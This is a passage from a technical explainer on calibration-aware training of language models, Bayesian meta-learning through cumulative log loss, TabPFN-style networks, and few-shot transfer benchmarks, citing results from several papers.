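| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
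| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR lowered calibration error in all nine comparisons. It usually reduced accuracy too, most often by less than three points. But the Llama model lost more than seven points, and its calibration error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on the model and the training setup, so a developer would need to measure it.

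Separate training seems to protect accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests, DCPO scored 72.2%, higher than both RLCR and correctness-only training. But its ECE was 0.22, worse than RLCR's 0.16, so its advantage in calibration isn't consistent.

DCPO's confidence reward may be part of the reason. It penalises the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the answer's own correctness with the share of right answers in a group of attempts at the same question. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts are weighted equally and the model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question. The target is then about 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which attempts are right, it does best by stating 85%, because that is the more common target.

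### How a good reward can still train badly

Even a reward with the right optimum can fail if the model never produces the behaviour it rewards. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models before any calibration training. In all three, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and wrong answers also had high confidence.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward over all values, then the gradient for that value's score in the network is

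$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the model states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 responses and 30% in the other. Stating 30% would earn a much better expected Brier score, but the gradient toward stating it is about 250 times smaller than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often. If training samples eight responses per question, fewer than one question in a hundred will have a response that states 30%.

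Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model was mostly shifting between a few high confidence values to match its average accuracy, much like the model that always states 60%. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

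Their solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of responses for every target value, so the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

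Starting RLCR from this model instead of the original lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds of questions. Accuracy on mathematics rose by about two points. Fine-tuning alone was not enough, because the fine-tuned model separated right from wrong answers less well than the original model on the other questions.

Fan and colleagues blame the practice of having the model write its confidence as text. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens, $H$ and $L$, and reads the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them at the end of its response:

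$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}$$

This number varies smoothly with the model's weights, so gradient descent can reduce its squared error directly. The model can learn to state 30% without first having to state it by chance. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake, when it trains the model to answer.

In the mathematics tests, CREDO's confidence scores allowed 372 different cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, while RLCR's allowed 15. Among the most confident half of answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. Some of the advantage remained when Fan and colleagues tested programming-trained models on mathematics, where CREDO's ECE was 0.12 and RLCR's was 0.17.

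If the possible answers form a fixed list and the right one is known, a designer can avoid reinforcement learning. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives a probability to every option in decisions such as which office should handle a court communication. They train it directly on proper scoring rules, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with an equivalent reward but avoids the noise from sampling answers. MAML's image classifiers learn in the same way. Some reinforcement learning is still useful for models that write long solutions, because a solution has to be written before anyone can mark it.

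### Overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks

Lee and Lee tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains when the questions change. Their method, RL-ARC, asks the model for a second number, its confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound. RLCR's reward stays, with an extra penalty:

$$\lambda_1 (q-r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad \lambda_2\, r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

Models trained on mathematics were then tested on science, trivia and other general questions. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on these questions fell from 0.22 under RLCR to 0.17. With the Llama model, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and accuracy on mathematics recovered from 52.1% to 56.7%.

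The extra penalty changes which stated confidence earns the highest reward. If both $\lambda$ values are 1, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.19 on average when the model states 50% and chooses the best value of $r$, and 0.20 when it states 40%. The reward therefore favours some underconfidence, although a deliberately wrong answer still earns less than an honest attempt. This bias could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would make an already well-calibrated model underconfident.

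## One loss that rewards both calibration and fast learning

A single loss can reward calibration and adaptation speed together. For *cumulative log loss*, a learner works through a new task one outcome at a time. Before each outcome, it states a probability for every possibility. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, and the total for the task is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

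Here $\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the learner gave to outcome $x_t$ after seeing only the earlier ones. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. An outcome adds 1 bit to the loss if the learner gave it 50%, 2 bits if 25%, and nothing if 100%.

### Five tosses of an unknown coin

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, heads, tails, heads. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), counting the tosses so far. A second rule always gives heads 50%. A third, bolder rule gives heads 50% on the first toss and then gives 99% to whichever side is ahead. The table shows the probability each rule gave to the side that came up.

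| Toss | Laplace's rule | Always 50% | 99% for the leading side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 67% | 50% | 99% |
| Heads | 75% | 50% | 99% |
| Tails | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Heads | 67% | 50% | 99% |
| Total loss | 4.91 bits | 5.00 bits | 7.69 bits |

From the second toss on, Laplace's rule and the 99% rule both favour heads every time and are right three times out of four, so their accuracy is the same. Their log loss differs because the single tail adds 6.64 bits to the loss for the 99% rule and only 2.32 for Laplace's rule.

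Each term in the sum is a proper score, so the learner does best on each toss by stating the probability it actually believes. Misstating a probability now doesn't help it later, because its predictions don't affect the coin. It also can't deliberately give a wrong answer with zero confidence, a loophole that had to be closed in RLCR, because the coin toss determines the outcome.

The sum also rewards speed. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a learner that gives heads 80% loses 0.72 bits per toss on average, and one that still gives 50% loses 1 bit, so each toss of delay adds an average of 0.28 bits to the sum. Two learners that both switch from 50% to 80% by the twentieth toss have the same final score, but the one that switches ten tosses sooner has a sum 2.8 bits lower on average. On a graph of loss against the number of outcomes seen, the sum is the area under the learning curve.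 Unlike a reward for improvement, the sum does not favor a learner that starts badly.

### Why the best learner is Bayesian

Suppose task $\theta$ appears in training with probability $P(\theta)$. A learner that doesn't know which task it has will see the sequence $x$ with probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)$$

This is the task mixture. Ortega and colleagues derive the best learner from it. Averaging the loss over tasks and sequences gives

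$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = -\sum_x \xi(x) \log \pi(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x \xi(x)\log \xi(x)}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \xi(x) \log \frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The entropy is the same for every learner. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \xi$, so the best learner predicts exactly as the mixture does. Its next prediction is

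$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

This is Bayesian prediction. The learner averages the predictions for all the tasks and weights each task by its probability given the outcomes so far.

If coins of every bias are equally common, Laplace's rule is the Bayesian predictor. Its average loss over five tosses is then 4.47 bits, which equals the entropy of the tosses. Always giving 50% loses 5.00 bits, a divergence of 0.53 bits. The 99% rule loses 8.21 bits on average if it gives 50% whenever the two sides are level, a divergence of 3.75 bits. On these coins, the overconfident rule's divergence is about seven times that of the rule that never learns.

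The network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without being given Bayes' rule. Whenever three heads in a row appear during training, the coins that produced them are mostly biased towards heads, in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns how often a fourth head follows has therefore learned the Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states formed nearly the same grid as the counts of heads and tails used in Laplace's rule.

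The derivation also bounds the best learner's extra loss from not being given the task in advance. The mixture assigns any sequence at least $P(\theta)$ times the probability that task $\theta$ assigns it. A Bayesian learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the task by at most $\log_2 (1/P(\theta))$ bits. With 1,024 equally common tasks, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence. For coins of every bias, the excess can keep growing, but slowly. After 100 tosses, it is at most $\log_2 101$, or 6.7 bits.

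### Learning as compression

Cumulative log loss is also the length of a compressed file. Suppose a sender and a receiver run identical copies of a learner. Before each outcome, both copies compute the same probabilities, so the sender can use short codes for likely outcomes and long codes for unlikely ones. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Both copies then learn from that outcome before the next one. With this method, called *prequential coding*, the sender never has to transmit the learned model, because the receiver's copy learns the same one.

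*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to explain why in-context learning works well with few examples. To produce a short file, the learner must find a model that fits the data, and find it early. Simple patterns can usually be learned from fewer examples than complicated ones, so minimising the file's length favours models that are simple as well as accurate. However, a learner could compress a single dataset to almost nothing by memorising it, so a fair count would include the length of a description of the learner itself. Elmoznino and colleagues address this by training the learner across many datasets, which leaves less room for memorising each one.

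To test the idea, the researchers trained two versions of the same transformer. One predicted the label of a new example. The other predicted the label of an example already in its context, so it was rewarded only for fitting data it had seen. Both had to compress the context into a short summary before predicting, so that the second version couldn't just look up the answer. The tasks were fitting straight lines, fitting sums of sine waves, and solving a version of Mastermind with eight-digit codes.

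With few examples, the version that predicted new labels did better on all three kinds of task, especially the harder ones. With many examples, the two versions did equally well. When both fitted curves to 15 noisy points, the version trained on old labels produced overly complicated curves that followed the noise.

They also trained a learner on only the second half of each sequence, so its early predictions didn't count. Its total loss over whole sequences was higher, and the training did less to favor simple models. A reward based only on the final score similarly ignores early performance, so it doesn't directly reward fast adaptation.

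A model trained with the right loss can still learn poorly. The transformer did better than an ordinary neural network trained from scratch on each Mastermind code when there were few examples, but worse when there were many, which suggests that the transformer was underfitting. Only a transformer without the short summary did well on that task.

Pretraining a language model on next-token prediction minimises the same loss over ordinary text, although later training with a correctness-only reward can make the model overconfident. Pretraining also doesn't guarantee good predictions on a new task. Given the rules of Mastermind and some examples, GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a higher loss than a baseline that used each answer's frequency so far as its predicted probability. More recently, ORBIT's training made a model much better at winning Mastermind, but a model can win without stating good probabilities.

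### Networks that learn from invented datasets

Neural processes (2018) train a network to read a set of examples and predict a distribution for new points. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) combined this approach with synthetic training data. The designer of such a network, called a *prior-data fitted network*, writes a program that generates datasets. Training then repeats three steps.

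1. Generate a dataset and hide the labels of some examples.
2. Give the network the remaining examples and ask for a probability distribution over each hidden label.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on the hidden labels.

The number of visible examples varies across datasets, so the network must predict well from both small and large sets. Although the loss isn't quite a running total over one sequence, the same derivation applies, and the loss is lowest when the network's predictions match Bayesian inference with the data-generating program as the prior.

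Müller and colleagues checked this on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth curves for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. The network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and in a plotted comparison the network was clearly closer than an attentive neural process. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times as fast. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match for a transformer on a different statistical problem.

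TabPFN applies the method to tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. The user supplies rows with known outcomes, and the network predicts the outcomes of new rows without changing its weights. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the original version trained on synthetic tables and could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version released in September 2026 that can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. This version ranks first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which applies proper scoring rules to predicted distributions. On a test with more difficult data, conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset did better on very large tables, on later time periods and on groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best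 of these networks.

### How well calibrated these networks are

*TabTune* (2025) reports an average ECE of 0.027 to 0.053 for TabPFN-2.5 on three collections of real tables. The model's calibration also carried over to data very unlike its training tables. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used other networks to turn images, text and sound into rows of numbers, and classified the rows with TabPFN-2.5. Across 22,820 tests, it had the best average rank of nine classifiers on both log loss and ECE.

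In representative tests, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between a half and a fifth of the other classifiers' average. That average includes weak competitors, and most of the classifiers had no correction for poor calibration. Its advantage in accuracy was narrower and appeared mainly with at least 50 examples per class and no more than 32 columns.

ECE is noisy on real data because nobody knows the true probabilities. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) avoided this problem by simulating patients whose true risks were known. The study, registered before the main run, compared TabPFN-3.5 and two similar networks, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples.

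TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks were about as close to the truth as the regression's in 44 of the 48 main scenarios, and closer in the other four. Those four each had only 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them, so the network had about six cases of it to learn from. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, each network was clearly better than the regression in 25% to 38% and clearly worse in none.

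Even with 3,000 patients, many samples gave poorly calibrated predictions. When the outcome affected 10% or 30% of patients, TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and the regression passed a basic calibration test in 63% to 83% of samples. When it affected 3%, they passed in 35% to 50%. This is consistent with the Bayesian result, which concerns calibration averaged over tasks and samples. A doctor has only one sample from one population, and the errors in that sample may all be in the same direction.

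TabICLv2 did much worse, apparently because of a setting applied after training. Its software divides the network's raw scores by 0.9 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the model passed the test in 8% to 13% of samples. When Ebrahim removed the division, it passed in 62% to 71%. Training with a proper scoring rule does not ensure that probabilities stay calibrated if developers adjust them afterwards.

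No method coped with a change in how common the outcome was. In data on sepsis, 4.9% of patients in the original population and 19% in the new one had the outcome, and every method's predicted risks were far too low. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients cut the average error from 12–14 percentage points to about 3. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found that nine such networks also generally ranked cases less accurately when the population changed, but it didn't measure calibration.

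### Putting calibration error in the outer loop

A designer could instead target calibration error directly. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) did this for image classifiers. Expected calibration error (ECE) has no useful gradient, because an answer is either in a bin or outside it, and either right or wrong. The paper replaced bin membership and correctness with smooth approximations, so that gradient descent could reduce the approximate error.

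Their inner loop trains the classifier on cross-entropy with *label smoothing*, which lowers the target for the correct class from 100% and spreads the difference over all the classes:

$$y^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\omega)\,y + \frac{\omega}{K}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\omega$ sets the amount of smoothing. A larger $\omega$ makes the classifier less confident. The outer loop adjusts a separate $\omega$ for each class to reduce the smooth ECE on images held out from the inner loop.

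The table compares this method with other ways of training the same network on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

| Training | Error, 10 classes | ECE, 10 classes | Error, 100 classes | ECE, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 5.0% | 0.042 | 22.9% | 0.088 |
| Smooth ECE added to the classifier's own loss | 10.2% | 0.038 | 29.5% | 0.044 |
| Outer loop on cross-entropy | 5.2% | 0.015 | 24.3% | 0.047 |
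| Outer loop on smooth ECE | 5.2% | 0.014 | 24.0% | 0.034 |

Adding smooth ECE to the classifier's own loss doubled its error rate on the ten-class task. Using it in the outer loop did little harm because there it could change only the amount of smoothing, while cross-entropy still trained the classifier to tell the classes apart. Most of the benefit came from tuning the smoothing on held-out images. Plain cross-entropy in the outer loop improved calibration nearly as much as smooth ECE did on 10 classes, and about three quarters as much on 100.

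Bohdal and colleagues also tuned the smoothing on held-out images they had damaged, for example by pixelating them or changing their brightness. This lowered average ECE from 0.138 to 0.094 on types and strengths of damage they had kept out of training, such as fog and motion blur. The same idea could work with a proper scoring rule, though the designer has to guess what kinds of change to simulate.

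Meta-Calibration doesn't reward fast learning. Its outer loop tunes the training of one classifier on one set of classes, and its loss doesn't depend on how many examples a new task would need.

### What the loss leaves out beyond the training tasks

The divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs in training. If a kind of task makes up a thousandth of the mixture, poor predictions on it add very little to the average loss, and tasks that never occur add nothing. Making training tasks more diverse brings more kinds of task into the average, but each is still weighted by how often it occurs.

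A prompt might steer the network toward a different mixture. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied when this can work. They trained small networks on coins of every bias, then searched for a short prompt that would make the networks predict optimally for a new target.

When the target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a "soft" prompt, consisting of six lists of numbers chosen by gradient descent, made the network's predictions optimal. No sequence of six ordinary tosses could do this, because six tosses are too few to establish the bias precisely.

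Prompts failed when the target was a mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, though both biases were in the training range. The ideal predictor for this mixture starts at 50%, moves to 68% after one head, and levels off just below 80% as more heads follow. Laplace's rule moves to 67% after one head, close to the ideal, but reaches 92% after ten heads in a row. A prompt of ten heads and ten tails would make it adapt too slowly, giving 52% after one more head and only 66% after ten.

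No sequence of tosses can fix this, because a learner that starts from coins of every bias ends up with beliefs that peak at a single bias, while the two-coin mixture needs peaks at both 20% and 80%. This argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, which can put the network in states that no real tosses would produce. Soft prompts helped but still fell short of optimal predictions, even with 25 lists of numbers instead of six. Updating all the network's weights did produce optimal predictions, and so did updating a small set of added weights in the transformer.

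Genewein and colleagues also expect prompts to fail when a task needs behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, though they note that this is hard to judge for large language models. Their experiments used only coin flips, so they show that the limit exists but not how often it matters for larger models.

Bayesian prediction can be a weakness when conditions change. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) considers images that contain both a reliable clue to the label and a complicated clue to where the image came from. The best predictor for the training mixture uses both clues, and it can fail on images from a new source. With little data, describing the complicated clue takes more bits than using it saves, so a learner that compresses well ignores it. With more data, the savings exceed the description length, and the learner starts to use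 the clue. More training data can therefore make the learner less reliable on images from new sources. In tests with altered images of handwritten digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicts.

### Why predicting well is not enough for exploring

Cumulative log loss can discourage a learner from gathering information if the learner can choose what it sees. Suppose it can toss either a coin that it knows always lands heads or one of unknown bias. Five tosses of the known coin add 0 bits of loss, while five tosses of the other add 4.47 bits on average, so the learner minimizes its loss by never tossing the coin it could learn about.

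A designer can avoid this by leaving the tosses the learner chooses out of the loss, then scoring its predictions for both coins afterward. Tossing the unknown coin would then lower the loss on those predictions, so the learner would have a reason to explore. This works when the goal is better predictions. If the goal is to earn reward, the designer also has to decide which predictions matter and how much.

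Ortega and colleagues describe another way to apply log loss to actions. During training, an expert that knows the task shows what it would do, and the learner is scored on the probability it gives to the expert's action. The learner then acts by sampling from its own predictions. The result is Thompson sampling, in which the learner chooses each action with a probability equal to its belief that the action is best.

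Training a learner to imitate an expert can fail to teach it to seek information. In the eleven-arm task from Wang and colleagues, an expert that already knows the best arm never pulls the arm that reveals it, so a learner that imitates the expert never does either. The learner has to try the other arms one by one, and earns only about half as much as the network that Wang and colleagues trained on reward.

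## Testing transfer in few-shot classification

To find out whether a meta-learner copes with tasks unlike those it trained on, researchers most often use image classification from a few examples. The museum's moth classifier could face test tasks that are unfamiliar to different degrees:

- *New tasks from familiar classes* use species from the training archive, in new photographs and new combinations.
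- *New classes from the same dataset* use species that the museum left out of training but photographed in the same way.
- *New datasets* use other subjects or other kinds of picture, such as birds or X-rays.
- *New kinds of task* ask for something else, such as tracing a moth's outline instead of naming its species.

A method that leads on familiar classes can trail on a new dataset, so a single score says little about transfer.

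### New classes from the same dataset

Most published few-shot scores, including MAML's on MiniImagenet, come from tests on new classes in the same dataset. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran four meta-learning methods under the same conditions and added a simple baseline. The baseline trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes. For each new task, it freezes the network and trains a new final layer on the support set. A variant uses a final layer that compares only the directions of feature vectors.

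With the small four-layer network common in earlier work and five examples per class, the baseline scored 62.5% on MiniImagenet and MAML scored 62.7%. The variant scored 66.4%, close to the best meta-learner's 66.6%. With one example per class, the baseline scored 42.1%, below MAML's 46.5%, but the variant scored 48.2%.

Earlier papers had underrated the baseline because they trained it without data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training photographs. Without augmentation, the baseline's five-example score fell to 54.5%. Raghu and colleagues measured almost the same score for features from ordinary classification when they found MAML's features clearly better.

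Accuracy depends on how the classifier uses the features, too. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020), Tian, Wang and colleagues also trained a network on all the training classes at once and froze it, then fitted a logistic regression to each task's support set. In one comparison with five examples per class, logistic regression scored 78.3%, while matching each query photograph to its nearest support photograph scored 70.0%. Raghu and colleagues compared features by a similar matching method, so they probably understated how useful ordinary features can be.

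With a 12-layer network, the full version of this method scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learner with a similar network, scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Tian and colleagues then trained a second copy of their network to match the first copy's probabilities as well as the true labels. Repeating this step raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%, though the same step might also help a meta-learner.

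### New datasets

Chen and colleagues also trained on MiniImagenet's everyday objects and tested on bird species. They used an 18-layer network and five examples per class.

| Method | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.6% |
| Baseline variant | 62.0% |
| Prototypical networks | 62.0% |
| Relation networks | 57.7% |
| Matching networks | 53.1% |
| MAML | 51.3% |

Prototypical, relation and matching networks all learn to compare a query image with the support images. Prototypical networks use the simplest method. They average the features of each class's support images and assign the query to the class with the nearest average.

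MAML did badly partly because it took only a few adaptation steps, while the baseline trained its new layer for 100. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 steps as well, its accuracy on birds rose substantially. Matching networks also improved when given a newly trained final layer. But extra training on the support set could harm prototypical networks when the test classes resembled the training classes.

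Moving from objects to birds is a modest change. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo et al., 2020) tested models on images of diseased crop leaves, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026), which still uses this benchmark, describes how far each set is from MiniImagenet. Leaf photographs are natural but specialised. Satellite images have natural colour but no perspective, and X-rays have neither.

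Accuracy tended to fall with every method as the images became less like natural photographs. Some meta-learners did worse than networks with random weights. According to *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020), training a network on ordinary classification and then fitting a new linear classifier worked best among the methods Guo and colleagues compared.

Later results depend on how the meta-learner adapts. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020), training a meta-learner for later fine-tuning helped slightly on images closer to MiniImagenet, but simple fine-tuning did better on more distant ones. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) added a module to meta-learning methods and then fine-tuned them on each new task. The fine-tuned models consistently beat a network with ordinary pre-training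 and the same amount of fine-tuning. Meta-learning can therefore help on new datasets, at least when the model is also fine-tuned on them.

### What meta-training adds

A meta-learner differs from the baseline in both its training and its method of adapting to a task. *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) separated the effects of these two differences. Its benchmark combines ten image datasets. Eight supply classes for both training and testing, while the other two, traffic signs and MSCOCO (a set of everyday objects), are used only for testing. The tasks vary in their number of classes and have unequal numbers of examples per class, as real tasks often do.

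Proto-MAML was the best method overall. It sets the final layer from each class's average features, as prototypical networks do, and then takes gradient steps, as MAML does. After training on all eight datasets, it had an average rank of 1.5 among seven methods, compared with 2.9 for prototypical networks, 3.6 for fine-tuning and 4.3 for MAML. On the two unseen datasets, fine-tuning scored 66.7% on traffic signs against Proto-MAML's 52.4%, but Proto-MAML scored higher on MSCOCO, 41.7% to 35.2%.

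To isolate the effect of meta-training, Triantafillou and colleagues took networks trained by ordinary classification and adapted them with the meta-learners' own methods. Meta-trained networks were usually slightly more accurate than these when all the training images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With eight training datasets, this advantage often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes lowered accuracy. Much of Proto-MAML's success therefore seems to come from its adaptation method.

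More varied training data also helped less than one might expect. Adding the other seven datasets to ImageNet raised Proto-MAML's accuracy on new Omniglot characters from 63.4% to 82.7%, but Omniglot was one of the added datasets. Its accuracy on MSCOCO fell by two points.

Tian and colleagues trained their baseline only on ImageNet and tested it on the same benchmark. It averaged 68.0% across the ten datasets. Picking the best of the seven original methods for each dataset gave an average of 60.9%. But they used published scores for the other methods and did not rerun them, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

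Ordinary pre-training also does well on newer benchmarks. In *Meta-Album* (2023), fine-tuning only the last layer beat MAML and matching networks, even though the meta-learners had trained on 60,000 tasks. In baseline tests for the *NeurIPS'22 Cross-Domain MetaDL competition* (2022), meta-learners did much better when they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, so pre-training and meta-learning can work together.

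*Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) questioned whether the earlier comparisons were fair. Miranda and colleagues gave pre-training and MAML the same architecture and optimiser and trained all the models to convergence. On average, pre-training did better on benchmarks with similar tasks, and MAML did better on benchmarks with varied ones. Both differences were small by the usual statistical standards, so they give little support to either method.

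### Why rankings change between familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) explain why tasks built from new MiniImagenet classes are not familiar tasks, even though the dataset's creators chose the training and test classes at random. MiniImagenet has only 64 training classes, and training draws thousands of tasks from them. If the test tasks came from the same distribution, their classes would almost certainly have appeared in training too.

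They used online shoe shopping as a truly familiar test, with training and test customers drawn from the same distribution. Each task represents a customer who likes shoes with a particular pair of attributes, and the model has to learn the pair from a few examples of shoes the customer likes and dislikes.

| Method | New customers, same distribution | New MiniImagenet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 77.7% | 76.2% |
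| MetaOptNet | 74.1% | 77.7% |

Prototypical networks led by more than three points on familiar tasks but trailed by 1.5 points on new classes. The simple baselines beat the meta-learners on new MiniImagenet classes but lost to the best meta-learner on new photographs of the training classes. A shop that trains on a random sample of its customers should therefore not choose a method by its MiniImagenet score on new classes.

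Testing on few classes adds another source of error. Setlur and colleagues compared two models whose true accuracies differed by half a percentage point over 120 new classes, using random sets of 20 classes, the number in MiniImagenet's test set. The worse model scored higher in 15% of these draws, and the better model's lead was at least twice its true size in another 25%. With 160 test classes from a larger dataset, the worse model never scored higher in 100 draws.

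In *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn examined MAML's features to find the cause of its weakness. They froze each trained network, gave it a new final layer and trained that layer to tell all the test classes apart at once. This measures how much useful information the features contain without requiring the network to learn from only a few examples.

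The features learned by fine-tuning did best in every setting, and those learned by MAML got worse as the network became deeper. MAML rewards features only for separating the few classes in each task, whereas ordinary classification has to separate all the training classes at once. Huisman and colleagues conclude that MAML specialises in learning quickly from little data on tasks like its training tasks, while fine-tuning can draw on more varied features. Consistent with this, MAML did worse on tasks with one example per class when it had trained on tasks with more.

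The link between varied features and transfer is inconsistent, however. Across all the methods and networks, feature quality correlated only modestly with few-shot accuracy when models moved from objects to birds (0.39) or from birds to objects (0.53). For MAML alone, the correlation was −0.85 from objects to birds and 0.90 from birds to objects. Less varied features may therefore be only part of the explanation.

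Meta-learning is better suited to small networks and scarce data. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) trained networks to detect earthquakes in five-second recordings. They simulated 243 tasks with different ground structures and kinds of earthquake, and mixed the signals with real background noise. They tested the networks on 102 simulated tasks that differed from the training tasks, and on 35 tasks made from real earthquakes.

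On the real earthquakes, Reptile and first-order MAML matched or beat ordinary training followed by fine-tuning in most conditions. They also improved faster in the first few steps and were less likely to overfit. Their advantage shrank as the networks grew from 389 weights to 274,017 and as the amount of data increased. With plenty of data per task, training a new network from scratch on each real task did better than either approach. These comparisons use the best accuracy reached at any point during fine-tuning, and a user would need extra labelled data to identify that point.

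Myren and colleagues also gave unusual training tasks more weight. Accuracy rose on the real earthquakes but fell on the simulated test tasks. In both cases, accuracy rose or fell with the similarity between the reweighted training tasks and the test tasks, so variety helped only when it increased that similarity.

### New kinds of task

Tests on new kinds of task are rarer. *Meta Omnium* (2023), a benchmark by Bohdal and colleagues, trains models to classify images, outline objects and locate key points such as joints. It then tests them on predicting continuous quantities from images, which they were not trained to do. A model that has only learned to classify images has no obvious way to predict a continuous quantity.

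Language tasks allow a finer test because they can combine familiar rules in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small invented languages in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Suppose "lom" means a blue dot, "pim" means a green dot and "lom keb" means three blue dots. A learner that has grasped the rule for "keb" should read "pim keb" as three green dots. The words change meaning from task to task, as class numbers do in the image tasks.

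The transformer was about as accurate as human participants, at roughly 80%, and made similar mistakes. It also did very well on standard tests that put familiar words in new combinations. But it failed completely on tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those in training.

Critics think Lake and Baroni claimed too much. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt and colleagues argue that such systems can combine rules systematically only under a narrow definition of the meta-learning setup, if at all. The results support a limited version of this criticism. A new invented language resembles the training tasks because the same kind of program generates it, but longer outputs and new sentence structures require something the training tasks did not. Similarly, the transformers that learned lines and sine waves failed on their sums.

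### Recognising an unfamiliar task

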